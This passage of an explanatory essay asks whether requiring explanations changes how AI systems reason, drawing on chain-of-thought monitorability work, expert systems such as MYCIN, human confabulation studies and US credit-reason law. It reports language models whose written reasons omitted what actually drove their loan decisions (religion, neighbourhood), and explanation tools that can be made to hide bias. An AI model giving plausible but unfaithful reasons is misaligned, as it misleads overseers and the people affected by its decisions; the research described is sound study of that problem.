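# Whether explanation requirements change how AI systems reason internally

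## What an explanation requirement asks for and what it could change

An explanation requirement is any rule, design restriction, training signal or instruction that makes an AI system give reasons people can follow. Lenders, hospitals and courts use AI systems in decisions that people may want to contest, and language model developers read their models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Relying on stated reasons in either case assumes that they at least partly reflect how the system reached its answer. Researchers disagree about how often they do, and about whether requiring reasons changes how a system reasons or only what it writes.

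### How a model reaches an answer

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and the last layer produces the answer, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them slightly over many examples to improve the outputs. The developers therefore know which outputs they rewarded, but not what procedure the weights carry out.

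A language model is a network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It writes by adding each prediction to the text and running again on the result. The text it writes before its final answer is its chain of thought (CoT). Since this text becomes part of the model's input, a chain of thought can be part of the computation as well as a description of it. A model's internal reasoning therefore includes its activations and any text it writes and then uses.

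Many recent models learned to produce their chains of thought through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model rewarded for a correct final answer and for placing its reasoning between set markers, but not for the content of that reasoning. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its chains of thought sometimes mixed English and Chinese. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that the only pressure such rewards put on the reasoning is to help produce a correct answer.

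### Where a requirement can act

A legal duty to explain falls on whoever uses the system. American lenders, for example, must give a refused applicant the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. The duty does not apply to the model directly, and a lender might respond by changing the model, buying another, or paying someone to write better refusal letters.

A restriction on form acts on the computation because the developer allows only models that a person can read, such as a points table or a short list of rules. The model then serves as its own explanation. But Jacovi and Goldberg warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) that someone still has to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". Their example is attention, the mechanism by which a network weighs parts of its input against each other. Researchers had treated attention weights as an explanation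 until later work cast doubt on that use.

A training signal changes a model's weights. When DeepSeek trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that belonged to the target language. The text became easier to read, and performance fell slightly. The reward measured only readability, so a false account of the reasoning in good English would have scored as well as a true one.

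An instruction in the prompt changes only the input. It is the easiest kind of requirement to impose and perhaps the least predictable. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open language models mortgage applications and a list of nine permitted reasons for refusal. They showed the models each application twice, once with data from a neighbourhood with a large minority population and once with data from a mostly White one. Adding an instruction that neighbourhood must influence neither the decision nor the reasons cut the gap in refusal rates from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points in one model, Llama-3.1-8B. In another, Qwen2.5-7B, the gap grew from 4.1 to 4.6 points.

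### Faithful, plausible, legible and human-like

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg drew this distinction because, in their view, much of the field had blurred it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even when the model's answer is wrong. For example, a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of the forecast, may be worse off than a judge who has no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to use leaves something out, so the practical question is whether it is faithful enough for its purpose.

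Legibility, meaning whether a person can follow the reasoning, is a separate matter. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, grade it from 0 to 4. Confused or mistaken reasoning can still score 4 if the reader can follow it. Any reasoning in a language other than the prompt's scores 0, even if it is sound. They chose to measure legibility partly because they saw no direct way to measure faithfulness, which would require a complete interpretation, which nobody has, of the model's internal computation as a reasoning process.

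An explanation can have some of these properties without the others. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic summarised in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model ran two computations in parallel, one estimating the sum and one determining its last digit, and then combined them. When asked how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That explanation is legible and describes what a person would do, but it is not faithful to the model's own computation.

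An explanation can also be faithful but describe a method people wouldn't use. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that several language models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by manipulating the helices, a procedure the paper calls the "Clock" algorithm. If that account is right, it is faithful, and a reader who knows some mathematics can follow it, but hardly anyone adds that way. A printout of every weight and activation would be trivially faithful, but nobody could follow it. A requirement for "an explanation" that doesn't specify which of these properties is needed may well produce whichever is easiest to provide.

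### A loan model that relies on postcode

Suppose a bank's model decides on loans partly by using the applicant's postcode. Postcodes may carry some information about repayment. They also correlate with race because of residential segregation, as *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) notes in a study of credit decisions. The bank must now send every refused applicant a letter giving reasons.

It could end up with a model that no longer uses postcode. The letter then gives income as the reason, and income did decide the case. This is replacement: the requirement has led the system to reason differently. Or the model could go on as before while the letter names the postcode, which is revelation. If the model goes on as before and the letter names income, the result is fabrication, a plausible but false account of unchanged reasoning. Finally, the bank could leave the loan model alone and have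 a second system write the letters. That is a post hoc explanation, an account produced after the decision by a method or model that took no part in it. (The words revelation and replacement come from Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, who apply them to the training of chains of thought.)

A counterfactual test can separate some of these outcomes. The tester changes one part of the input, here the postcode, keeps everything else fixed, and runs the model again. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) record two yes-or-no values for each pair of runs. Influence (I) is 1 if the change altered the decision, and mention (M) is 1 if the explanation cites the changed factor. A faithful explanation has I = M. In their illustration, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report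 and picks "to be helpful" as the motive. If inserting the word "secretly" flips the answer to "to take credit", a faithful explanation has to mention the secrecy.

For the loan model the test would come out as follows.

| Outcome | Reason in the letter | Decision when only the postcode changes | Does the letter mention postcode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Income too low | Stays the same | No |
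| Revelation | Postcode | Changes for some applicants | Yes |
| Fabrication | Income too low | Changes for some applicants | No |
| Post hoc explanation | Whatever the second system produces | Changes for some applicants | Only if the second system picked up the postcode's effect |

Replacement and fabrication produce identical letters. An applicant or a regulator cannot tell from the letter which has happened, because the difference is in what the model does when given a different postcode. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A letter that names the postcode also proves little by itself, because the decision may never have depended on it (I = 0, M = 1). A second system trained on explanations written by people will tend to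 produce similar ones, with no guarantee that they match the loan model.

The tester has to run many applications and compare refusal rates, because testing a single applicant may not show whether postcode matters. Even a model that relies heavily on postcode will refuse someone with almost no income, whatever their postcode.

Two recent experiments come close to this example. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran seven language models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, among other tasks, varying one attribute at a time. In one pair, adding a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. In its chain of thought, the model described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it refused the loan, and as outweighed by good credit when it approved it. Either chain of thought, seen alone, would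 look like ordinary underwriting. The overall effect was small, with approvals 3.7 percentage points more common for minority religions, but the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

The mortgage study by Agarwal and colleagues is closer still, since it varied only the neighbourhood's relative income and minority share. It used 8,373 pairs built from real applications. In New York, Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications with data from a Hispanic neighbourhood and 34.0% of the same applications with data from a mostly White one. The stated reasons also changed. Among New York applicants refused in both versions, the model cited collateral for 39.7% with the Hispanic neighbourhood's data and 25.4% with the White one's, although the loan-to-value ratio was identical. A finance-tuned model cited credit history more often for some minority neighbourhoods,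 even though the prompt contained no credit history.

This looks like fabrication, but "neighbourhood" was not among the nine permitted reasons. The closest option was "Other", so the requirement had almost ruled out an honest answer. The models were also small and had no credit scores to use, which may have made them rely more on neighbourhood than a real lender's system would. One model, Mistral-7B, fits none of the rows in the table, because its decisions hardly varied with the neighbourhood but its stated reasons did. In New York, its stated reason was "Other" in 51.3% of refusals for Hispanic neighbourhoods, against 7.7% for the matched White ones.

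The counterfactual test has limits. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* objects that changing one field while holding related fields fixed can create applicants of a kind that rarely exists in the population. It instead compares real applicants from different groups with similar finances, without claiming that this establishes causation. The test can also miss proxies. If a bank deleted the postcode but kept, for example, the branch where the applicant banks, a model could recover much of the same information from the branch, and the postcode test would find no effect. And the test covers only the factors that somebody thought to vary. Still, unlike asking readers whether the letter sounds right, it can refute an explanation, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires of any check.

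### Two positions

One position holds that a duty to explain shapes the reasoning, because reasons have to be found before anyone can give them. A lender that must state its real reasons, and expects somebody to test them, has little use for a model whose reasons it cannot discover or would not dare to publish. If the model relies on applicants' postcodes, the lender would have to replace it, because an invented explanation would fail the test and it would not want to disclose the real one.

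The argument has a more mechanical version for language models. Nearly all of them use the Transformer design, in which information moves upwards through a fixed number of layers for each word. The model can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it as text and reading it back in. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. In such cases, a requirement on the text is also a requirement on the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues caution that the text may not contain all the reasoning that matters, and that people can read it only because models have so far tended to use words the way people do. The argument does not apply to short tasks. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, the mortgage applications had eight fields and the models answered in two lines,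 giving the decision before the reasons, so the written reasons cannot have influenced the decision.

The opposing position is that solving and explaining are different skills, which a model learns from different material. Anthropic suggests that the model in the addition example learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do sums without such a guide and developed its own method. Models can also take several steps without writing any of them. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude activated an internal representation of Texas on the way to "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with California's, the answer became "Sacramento". Anthropic also found such intermediate steps in a particular set of internal patterns, which influenced the model's performance even when the steps never appeared in its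 output.

If the skills are separate, developers can train them separately. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes training one model only to get answers right, freezing it, and then training a second "translator" model to put its solutions into a form that weaker systems can check, without changing the answers. DeepSeek argues that a model made to copy human reasoning can do no better than the human examples allow, which is a reason to want such a split. On this view, an explanation requirement need not reduce capability or change the solver at all.

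The translator suits mathematics particularly well because a valid proof justifies its conclusion however the solver reached it. But a second system could give a sound case for refusing a loan, and the applicant would still not know whether the first system had refused it because of their postcode.

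## Expert systems and people asked to give reasons, 1970s to 1990s

Both positions are older than language models. Researchers first developed them for expert systems, programs that solve problems in a narrow field using knowledge from human experts, usually written as if-then rules. Developers could read every rule, so a faithful explanation was easy to produce, but it was often not the explanation people wanted. Some researchers responded by changing how the program reasoned, and others by writing the explanation separately.

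### MYCIN's chain of rules

MYCIN, a program built at Stanford University in the 1970s, identified the bacteria causing severe infections and recommended antibiotics. It worked backwards from a goal, such as finding out which organism was causing a patient's meningitis. It collected every rule with a conclusion about the organism and checked each rule's conditions. If it didn't yet know whether a condition was met, finding out became a new goal, and it checked the rules for that goal in the same way. It settled some goals by asking the physician.

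Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the edited version of a 1983 article, reprints a consultation in which the program asks whether J. Smith is a compromised host (someone with weakened defences). The physician types WHY instead of answering. The program prints that this "will aid in determining whether J.Smith is immunosuppressed", followed by Rule 343, under which a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. Each further WHY moves one step up the chain of rules towards the diagnosis. The second brings up Rule 395, under which a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids. The third brings up Rule 543, under which corticosteroids in a patient with bacterial meningitis are evidence for *E. coli*, with a weight of 0.4, and for two other organisms.

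HOW works the other way, from a conclusion to its support. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example in which a physician asks how the program knew that an organism could grow with or without oxygen. The program cites Rule 027 and a certainty of 0.8. When the physician asks the same about the organism's Gram stain, a standard laboratory test, the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

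MYCIN could explain its reasoning because it stored every goal it pursued and every rule it tried. Its developers had also composed the rules from a library of only 60 standard functions, each with a template for turning it into English. Programmers wrote the explanation routines' information about how MYCIN selected rules by hand. Otherwise the explanation and the diagnosis drew on the same material, which made MYCIN's explanations about as faithful as explanations can be.

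### What the rules left out

Clancey found that this faithfulness was of little use to students. He was building GUIDON, a program to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, and had expected to reuse MYCIN's explanations. One rule forbids prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under 8. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay in 1975 about why this simple rule was so hard to understand. MYCIN could state the rule but not the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A physician who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule, for example when the infection might kill the child, but MYCIN could not make that exception.

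The rules also left out strategy. Rule 535, which concerns alcoholism, requires that the infection is meningitis, that it is bacterial, that the patient is over 17 and that the patient is an alcoholic. The first two conditions move the program from general diagnoses to specific ones, while the age condition only prevents it from asking whether a child drinks. The rule doesn't record these different purposes, so the program could not explain them. It asked about alcoholism before steroids only because rule 535 comes before rule 543. The rules were numbered in the order people had entered them, so a student who treated MYCIN's questions as a model of diagnosis would have been learning the order of entry.

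Clancey and a colleague therefore reorganised the rules into a new program, NEOMYCIN. This took many hours of consultation with the people who had written the original rules, to work out what the clauses were for. MYCIN had tried its rules exhaustively, in numerical order. NEOMYCIN instead kept a changing list of hypotheses, and general rules called meta-rules determined what to do with it. One meta-rule, for example, considered the common causes of a disease, and another then considered the unusual ones. The meta-rules searched a separate taxonomy of medical facts. Before asking about a low white-cell count, which points to certain bacteria, NEOMYCIN asked whether the patient was a compromised host, as an efficient physician would.

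NEOMYCIN is an early case of replacement. Clancey needed a strategy that students could follow, so he built a program that used one. But the episode also supports the opposing position, because MYCIN had already diagnosed well without a strategy that anyone could explain. The case for the new design was that it would be better for teaching, handle unfamiliar patients better and be easier to modify.

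Clancey did not go as far as making the program reason from causes, even though the tetracycline rule lacked them. Many steps in how an infection develops, such as where the bacteria entered the body, cannot be observed directly. Physicians often infer these steps from the diagnosis, then use them to check that everything fits. A student who always worked from the causal model would be slow. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken.

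Some justifications were useful without being true. Medical students remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists had discredited that explanation, but the rule was correct. By 1993 Clancey regarded rule justifications in general as "post-hoc design rationales", which help people interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct.

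### XPLAIN and the reasons behind a program

Clancey had to recover the missing reasons from the rule authors years later. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) tried to capture such reasons while a program was being written. His test case was a program that advised physicians on digitalis, a heart drug whose useful dose is close to its poisonous one. An earlier version produced explanations by translating its code into English. For a patient with too much calcium in the blood, it reported setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and adding hypercalcemia to a list. This was accurate, but much of it was bookkeeping, and it did not explain why calcium matters. The programmers had used that knowledge to write the program but left it out of the code because the program ran without it.

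Swartout had a second program write the adviser and keep a record of how it did so. That program started with a domain model and a set of domain principles. The domain model held causal facts, such as that high calcium, low potassium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a fatal rhythm. The domain principles were general procedures. One was, in effect, to lower the dose if a patient has a condition that adds to a drug's dangerous effects.

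The program writer matched this principle against the causal facts, found high calcium and low potassium, and generated a check for each. It stored the matches in a tree that ran from the goal of administering digitalis down to basic operations such as multiplication. When a physician asked why the adviser needed the potassium level, an explanation routine read the tree and printed the causal chain. If the physician then asked about calcium, the routine gave a shorter answer that pointed out the analogy with potassium.

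Writing the reasons down sometimes changed the program. The old adviser treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as another condition that increases sensitivity to digitalis, and reduced the dose accordingly. But myxedema did not fit the new principle, because its effect did not add to the others in the required way. Swartout returned to the medical literature and found that the disease slows the excretion of digitalis through the kidneys, so that the drug accumulates. Myxedema therefore belonged in the part of the program that models excretion.

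This is good evidence that a duty to explain shapes reasoning, since the search for a reason exposed a mistake that had gone unnoticed in the working program. But it is a single episode, and Swartout did the rethinking. Explaining itself to physicians did not make the finished adviser better at reasoning.

Swartout accepted that some explanations could be unfaithful to the program. He noted that teachers tell "white lies" when they start with a simplified account, and suggested that XPLAIN could keep old versions of a program for this purpose. It might first tell a new user that the adviser cuts the dose by a fixed percentage when potassium falls below a threshold, and only later explain that the current version reduces the dose on a sliding scale.

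### Explanations built separately

Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, treated faithful explanations as necessary for trust. Their "fidelity" requirement was that an explanation facility generate its text directly from the knowledge the system used to solve problems. Text that a programmer writes in advance may stop matching the program when someone changes the code.

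Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, took the opposite approach. They objected that existing explanations were little more than traces of detailed steps, which suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than its users. They treated explanation as a separate problem, to be solved by a separate process with its own knowledge. *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004) describes how their prototype, REX, worked. The expert system supplied clues about its reasoning, and a filter selected which ones to pass on. The explainer then searched its own knowledge for concepts that would justify those clues, and another module put the result into English. Recent proposals for a solver with a separate translator divide the work in much the same way.

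Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, points out that separating the explainer from the solver would let developers worry less about whether users could follow the solver's method. If the method was too complicated, the explainer could substitute a more understandable one. It could also add textbook knowledge that the solver had never used. Such explanations were less faithful, because a substituted method is not the one that produced the answer. REX offered a compromise by allowing different degrees of coupling between the explanation and the solver's trace.

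In *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, Kühn and Birk (1993) produced explanations without using the solver's trace at all, then asked whether they were deceiving the user. Their tool, RIETO, justified plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe. If a user asked why a plan called for a cutting insert of size 15, RIETO answered with a rule that medium cuts need a square insert of that size. If the user asked further questions, it gave the reason for the rule and the textbook it came from. The solver might have chosen the insert another way.

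Kühn and Birk concede the objection for developers, who need to verify that the system applies its knowledge correctly, but argue that users mainly want to know whether the plan is any good. They compare three plans: the one that would work best in practice (S<sub>O</sub>), the one the solver proposes (S<sub>P</sub>), and the one for which the explainer can give the most convincing arguments (S<sub>E</sub>). The explainer misleads the user if S<sub>E</sub> is far from S<sub>O</sub>, while the distance between S<sub>P</sub> and S<sub>E</sub> matters less. They also expect S<sub>E</sub> to be better than S<sub>P</sub>, because the explainer can apply all the relevant knowledge to one detail at a time, whereas the solver probably had to ignore some of it to find a plan at all. Such an explainer can even criticise the solver's plan.

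This is reasonable for a lathe, because a machinist can judge a plan on its merits, but the refused loan applicant needs the solver's actual reasons. The claim that S<sub>E</sub> will be better is also an assumption, and an error in the knowledge base shared by the two processes could mislead both.

Wick also saw a way for a separate explainer to influence the solver. People who describe a work problem to a colleague often notice something they had missed. Similarly, an explainer that tried to justify rules a system had learned from experience might find exceptions to them, and the solver could then change its strategy. On this view, explaining could improve reasoning even if the two processes were separate, but Wick was describing only a possibility. A decade later, Lacave and Díez found that explanation methods had seldom reached real-world use, and that most expert systems of the day gave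 even poorer explanations than MYCIN had.

### People who misreport their reasons

Wick defended reconstruction partly by comparison with human experts, who remember only some of the steps they took to solve a problem and fill in the rest from general knowledge. Psychologists had already found that people can get those missing steps wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose those further to the right more often (12%, 17%, 31% and 40%, from left to right). None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it.

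In another of their experiments, students memorised word pairs and later answered seemingly unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across all the word pairs, such cues doubled the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. The students rarely mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

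Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked why they made a choice often rely on a shared theory of what usually causes such choices. That would explain why people who had only heard a situation described tended to name the same influences as the participants. This is fabrication in the sense used for the loan model, except that the participants believed their own accounts.

Critics questioned how much the experiments proved. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that the experimenters inferred an influence by comparing groups, but each participant saw only one version of the materials and so could not make that comparison. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in a 2014 review that the shoppers may have inspected the stockings from left to right and, finding no difference, favoured the pair they had looked at most recently. A shopper who reasoned that way could deny that position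 mattered without being clearly wrong. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thinking more reliably when they speak while solving a problem than when asked afterwards why they did something.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found the same basic result in 2005 with a design that avoids some of these objections. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs and asked the participant to explain choosing a face they had rejected. Participants noticed the swap at once on about 13% of those trials. On many of the others they gave reasons, some of which cited features that only the rejected face had.

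### When giving reasons changes the decision

Wilson and Jonathan Schooler tested whether looking for reasons changes a judgement. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), 49 students tasted five strawberry jams that trained tasters for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others wrote about something unrelated. The ratings of students who gave no reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with the trained tasters' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who gave reasons. The ratings of students who gave reasons agreed with what they had written, which suggests that they had adjusted their liking to fit what they could put into words.

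Replacement made the judgement worse in this case. In a 1993 follow-up, students chose a free poster. Of those who had to give reasons, 36% took a humorous poster rather than an art print, compared with 5% of the others. A few weeks later, those who had given reasons were less satisfied with their choice.

The jam study was small and measured quality by agreement with experts. Those experts had scored each jam on a list of specific characteristics, so analysis doesn't harm taste in people with the training and vocabulary for it. The effect also depends on the task. John McMackin and Paul Slovic found in 2000 that giving reasons worsened students' predictions of how much other people would like advertisements, but improved their estimates of quantities such as the length of the Amazon.

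Other research asked what happens when people expect to justify themselves to somebody else. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed it in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability improves thinking only under rather specific conditions. People must learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know the audience's views. The audience must be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached the decision. People who know what the audience thinks tend to adopt its view, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments to defend their position.

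In one of Tetlock's experiments, participants read the evidence in a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Normally, they gave too much weight to the evidence they read first. This bias disappeared among participants who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict, but telling participants only after they had read the evidence made no difference.

Even when people know before deciding that they will have to justify their answer, they can favour a defensible answer over the best one. Itamar Simonson found in 1989 that consumers who expected to justify a choice were more likely to pick a compromise between extremes, which is easy to defend. Tetlock and Richard Boettger found that people who had to justify their predictions of a student's grades gave more weight to irrelevant details about the student, apparently because they were trying to use everything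 they had been told.

Later work qualified the review's case for accountability based on process. In a ten-month tournament reported in 2017, Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, including Tetlock, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than unaccountable ones. Those held accountable for accuracy did better than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters accountable for their reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, and people who read what they had written became more accurate.

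## Laws that demand reasons and models restricted to explainable forms, 1974 to 2026

The US Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the ban to race, religion and other grounds, and required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees the Act, reviewed the purposes of this requirement in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It was meant to help applicants improve their credit standing or correct mistakes, and to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions. Congress was therefore relying on the idea that a duty to explain changes the decision, long before most lenders used machine learning.

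### Finding the reasons in a scorecard

Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not let a lender say only that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and to include all the principal ones. If the age of the applicant's car counted against them, the lender has to name it, even if its connection to repaying a loan isn't clear to the applicant. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

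The commentary also requires the reasons to come from the process that made the decision. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses them, the letter must give the officer's reasons, even if the score used the same factors. An explainer like REX, which could justify a conclusion with knowledge the solver had never used, would not meet this standard.

Much of the commentary assumes that the lender uses a scorecard, a table of points assigned to facts about an applicant, and approves applicants whose total reaches a pass mark. Developers usually set the points by logistic regression, a statistical method that adds up each factor's effect on the logarithm of the odds of repayment. They then scale the points so that, for example, every 20 points doubles the odds.

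On an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 180, an applicant scores 150. Being 30 points short multiplies the odds of repayment by 2<sup>−30/20</sup>, or about 0.35. If people at the pass mark repay at odds of 20 to 1, this applicant's odds are about 7 to 1. To find the reasons for the rejection, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average. Under the commentary, the lender may use the average for applicants who only just passed or the average for all applicants.

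| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Points lost | Average of all applicants | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two late payments in the past year | 25 | 45 | 20 | 50 | 25 |
| Card balances at 80% of the limit | 20 | 38 | 18 | 40 | 20 |
| Oldest account opened three years ago | 30 | 36 | 6 | 52 | 22 |
| One recent application for credit | 40 | 30 | −10 | 36 | −4 |
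| Eight years at the same address | 35 | 33 | −2 | 32 | −3 |
| Total | 150 | 182 | 32 | 210 | 60 |

A lender that gives two reasons would name late payments and card balances if it used the first average, and late payments and the age of the oldest account if it used the second. Both letters would be accurate, because "the principal reasons" depend on which average the lender uses for comparison. The model does not determine that choice, even when anyone can read the whole model.

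The effect of any change is easy to work out because the scorecard adds up points. Suppose it gives 60 points to applicants with no late payments, where this applicant got 25. With no late payments, this applicant would have scored 185, enough to pass. The lender could put that in the letter, but Regulation B does not require it to.

### Whether the duty kept models simple

Fair Isaac, now called FICO, sold its first scorecard in 1958, before the duty existed. The question is whether the duty kept lenders using scorecards after more complex models became available.

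Fraud detection offers a rough comparison with credit scoring. From the early 1990s card issuers used neural networks to spot fraudulent transactions, most famously in a system called Falcon, while credit scoring stayed largely with scorecards. The duty to give reasons may explain some of this difference, since blocking a suspicious payment does not normally require a letter of reasons. But fraud also changes faster than creditworthiness and produces far more data, which would favour neural networks anyway. The duty also did not keep AI out of lending entirely. Barr (2025), in a speech as a governor of the US Federal Reserve, recalled that another governor had noted the use of AI in consumer loan underwriting as early as 1997.

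A neural network that the credit bureau Equifax announced in 2018 is better evidence, because Equifax designed it around the need to give reasons. An ordinary network might lower an applicant's score for a second late payment and raise it for a third. An applicant with two late payments could then lose points for having too few, which a lender could not sensibly give as a reason. Equifax restricted its network during training to be monotonic, meaning that each factor could push the score in only one direction. The network could still capture some patterns that a scorecard would miss, but it could not learn relationships like the one between late payments and score in this example. This is replacement, although the restriction ensures only that the reasons point in a sensible direction, and somebody still has to work out which factors mattered most.

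CFPB staff wrote in 2020 that uncertainty about how existing rules applied to AI might be slowing its adoption in underwriting. They were reporting an impression and had not measured the effect. The duty to give reasons covers every American consumer lender, so there is no obvious group of exempt lenders to use for comparison.

Other lenders moved to complex models and explained them afterwards. The online lender Upstart told investors in 2020 that its models used more than a thousand variables. Zest AI, which sells underwriting software, published a method in 2019 for attributing a decision to its inputs even when the model combined neural networks with large sets of decision trees. The research group FinRegLab surveyed the market in 2021 and found that some lenders restricted the model in advance, while others relied on explanation software. The duty to give reasons seems to have influenced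 model design without determining it.

### Explanations fitted to a complex model

LIME and SHAP became the best-known ways to explain a model from outside. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to copies closer to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, starts from an average prediction and reveals the applicant's actual details one at a time, recording how much the prediction moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order, or estimates that average when there are too many. The contributions add up exactly to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average one.

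On the scorecard above, with all applicants as the comparison, SHAP would give the last column of the table with the signs reversed, so it agrees with one of the methods that Regulation B's commentary accepts. SHAP values are harder to interpret when factors interact. Suppose a model takes off 40 points only if an applicant has both a late payment and high card balances, and SHAP compares an applicant who has both with one who has neither. SHAP assigns all 40 points to whichever factor it reveals second, so each factor averages 20 over the two possible orders. The applicant might reasonably conclude that clearing the late payment would recover 20 points, when it would recover all 40.

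Both methods also share the counterfactual test's problem with unrealistic applicants. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a lender could make such explanations look innocent while its decisions stayed biased. The methods can still help a lender acting in good faith. FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested commercial and open-source explanation tools on credit models, partly by running counterfactual tests on the factors the tools named. Some tools identified influential factors reliably, but results varied between tools and models, and no tool was best at everything.

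In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders not to use a complex algorithm if it would prevent them from giving specific and accurate reasons. On this reading, the duty to state reasons in letters to applicants also limits which models lenders can use. The CFPB added in a note that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which might not be possible with less interpretable models.

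*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that a lender could not rely on the CFPB's sample checklist when the listed reasons were not the real ones. Industry lawyers at Covington objected in *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023) that the agency had consulted nobody, created legal uncertainty and shown hostility to new technology. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents on its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*.

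The practical effect may be smaller than it sounds. The Act, Regulation B and the commentary all remain, including an older instruction in the regulation's appendix that a lender may not simply tick the closest reason on the form. The explicit statement that these rules put some models off limits is gone. States can also act. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over allegations that included giving inaccurate reasons in refusal notices. Colorado will go further on disclosure from 1 January 2027. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions affecting customers, show refused customers all the data the AI used, and let them correct errors. A list of all the data is harder to fake than a list of reasons, but it does not show which items mattered.

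### The European duties

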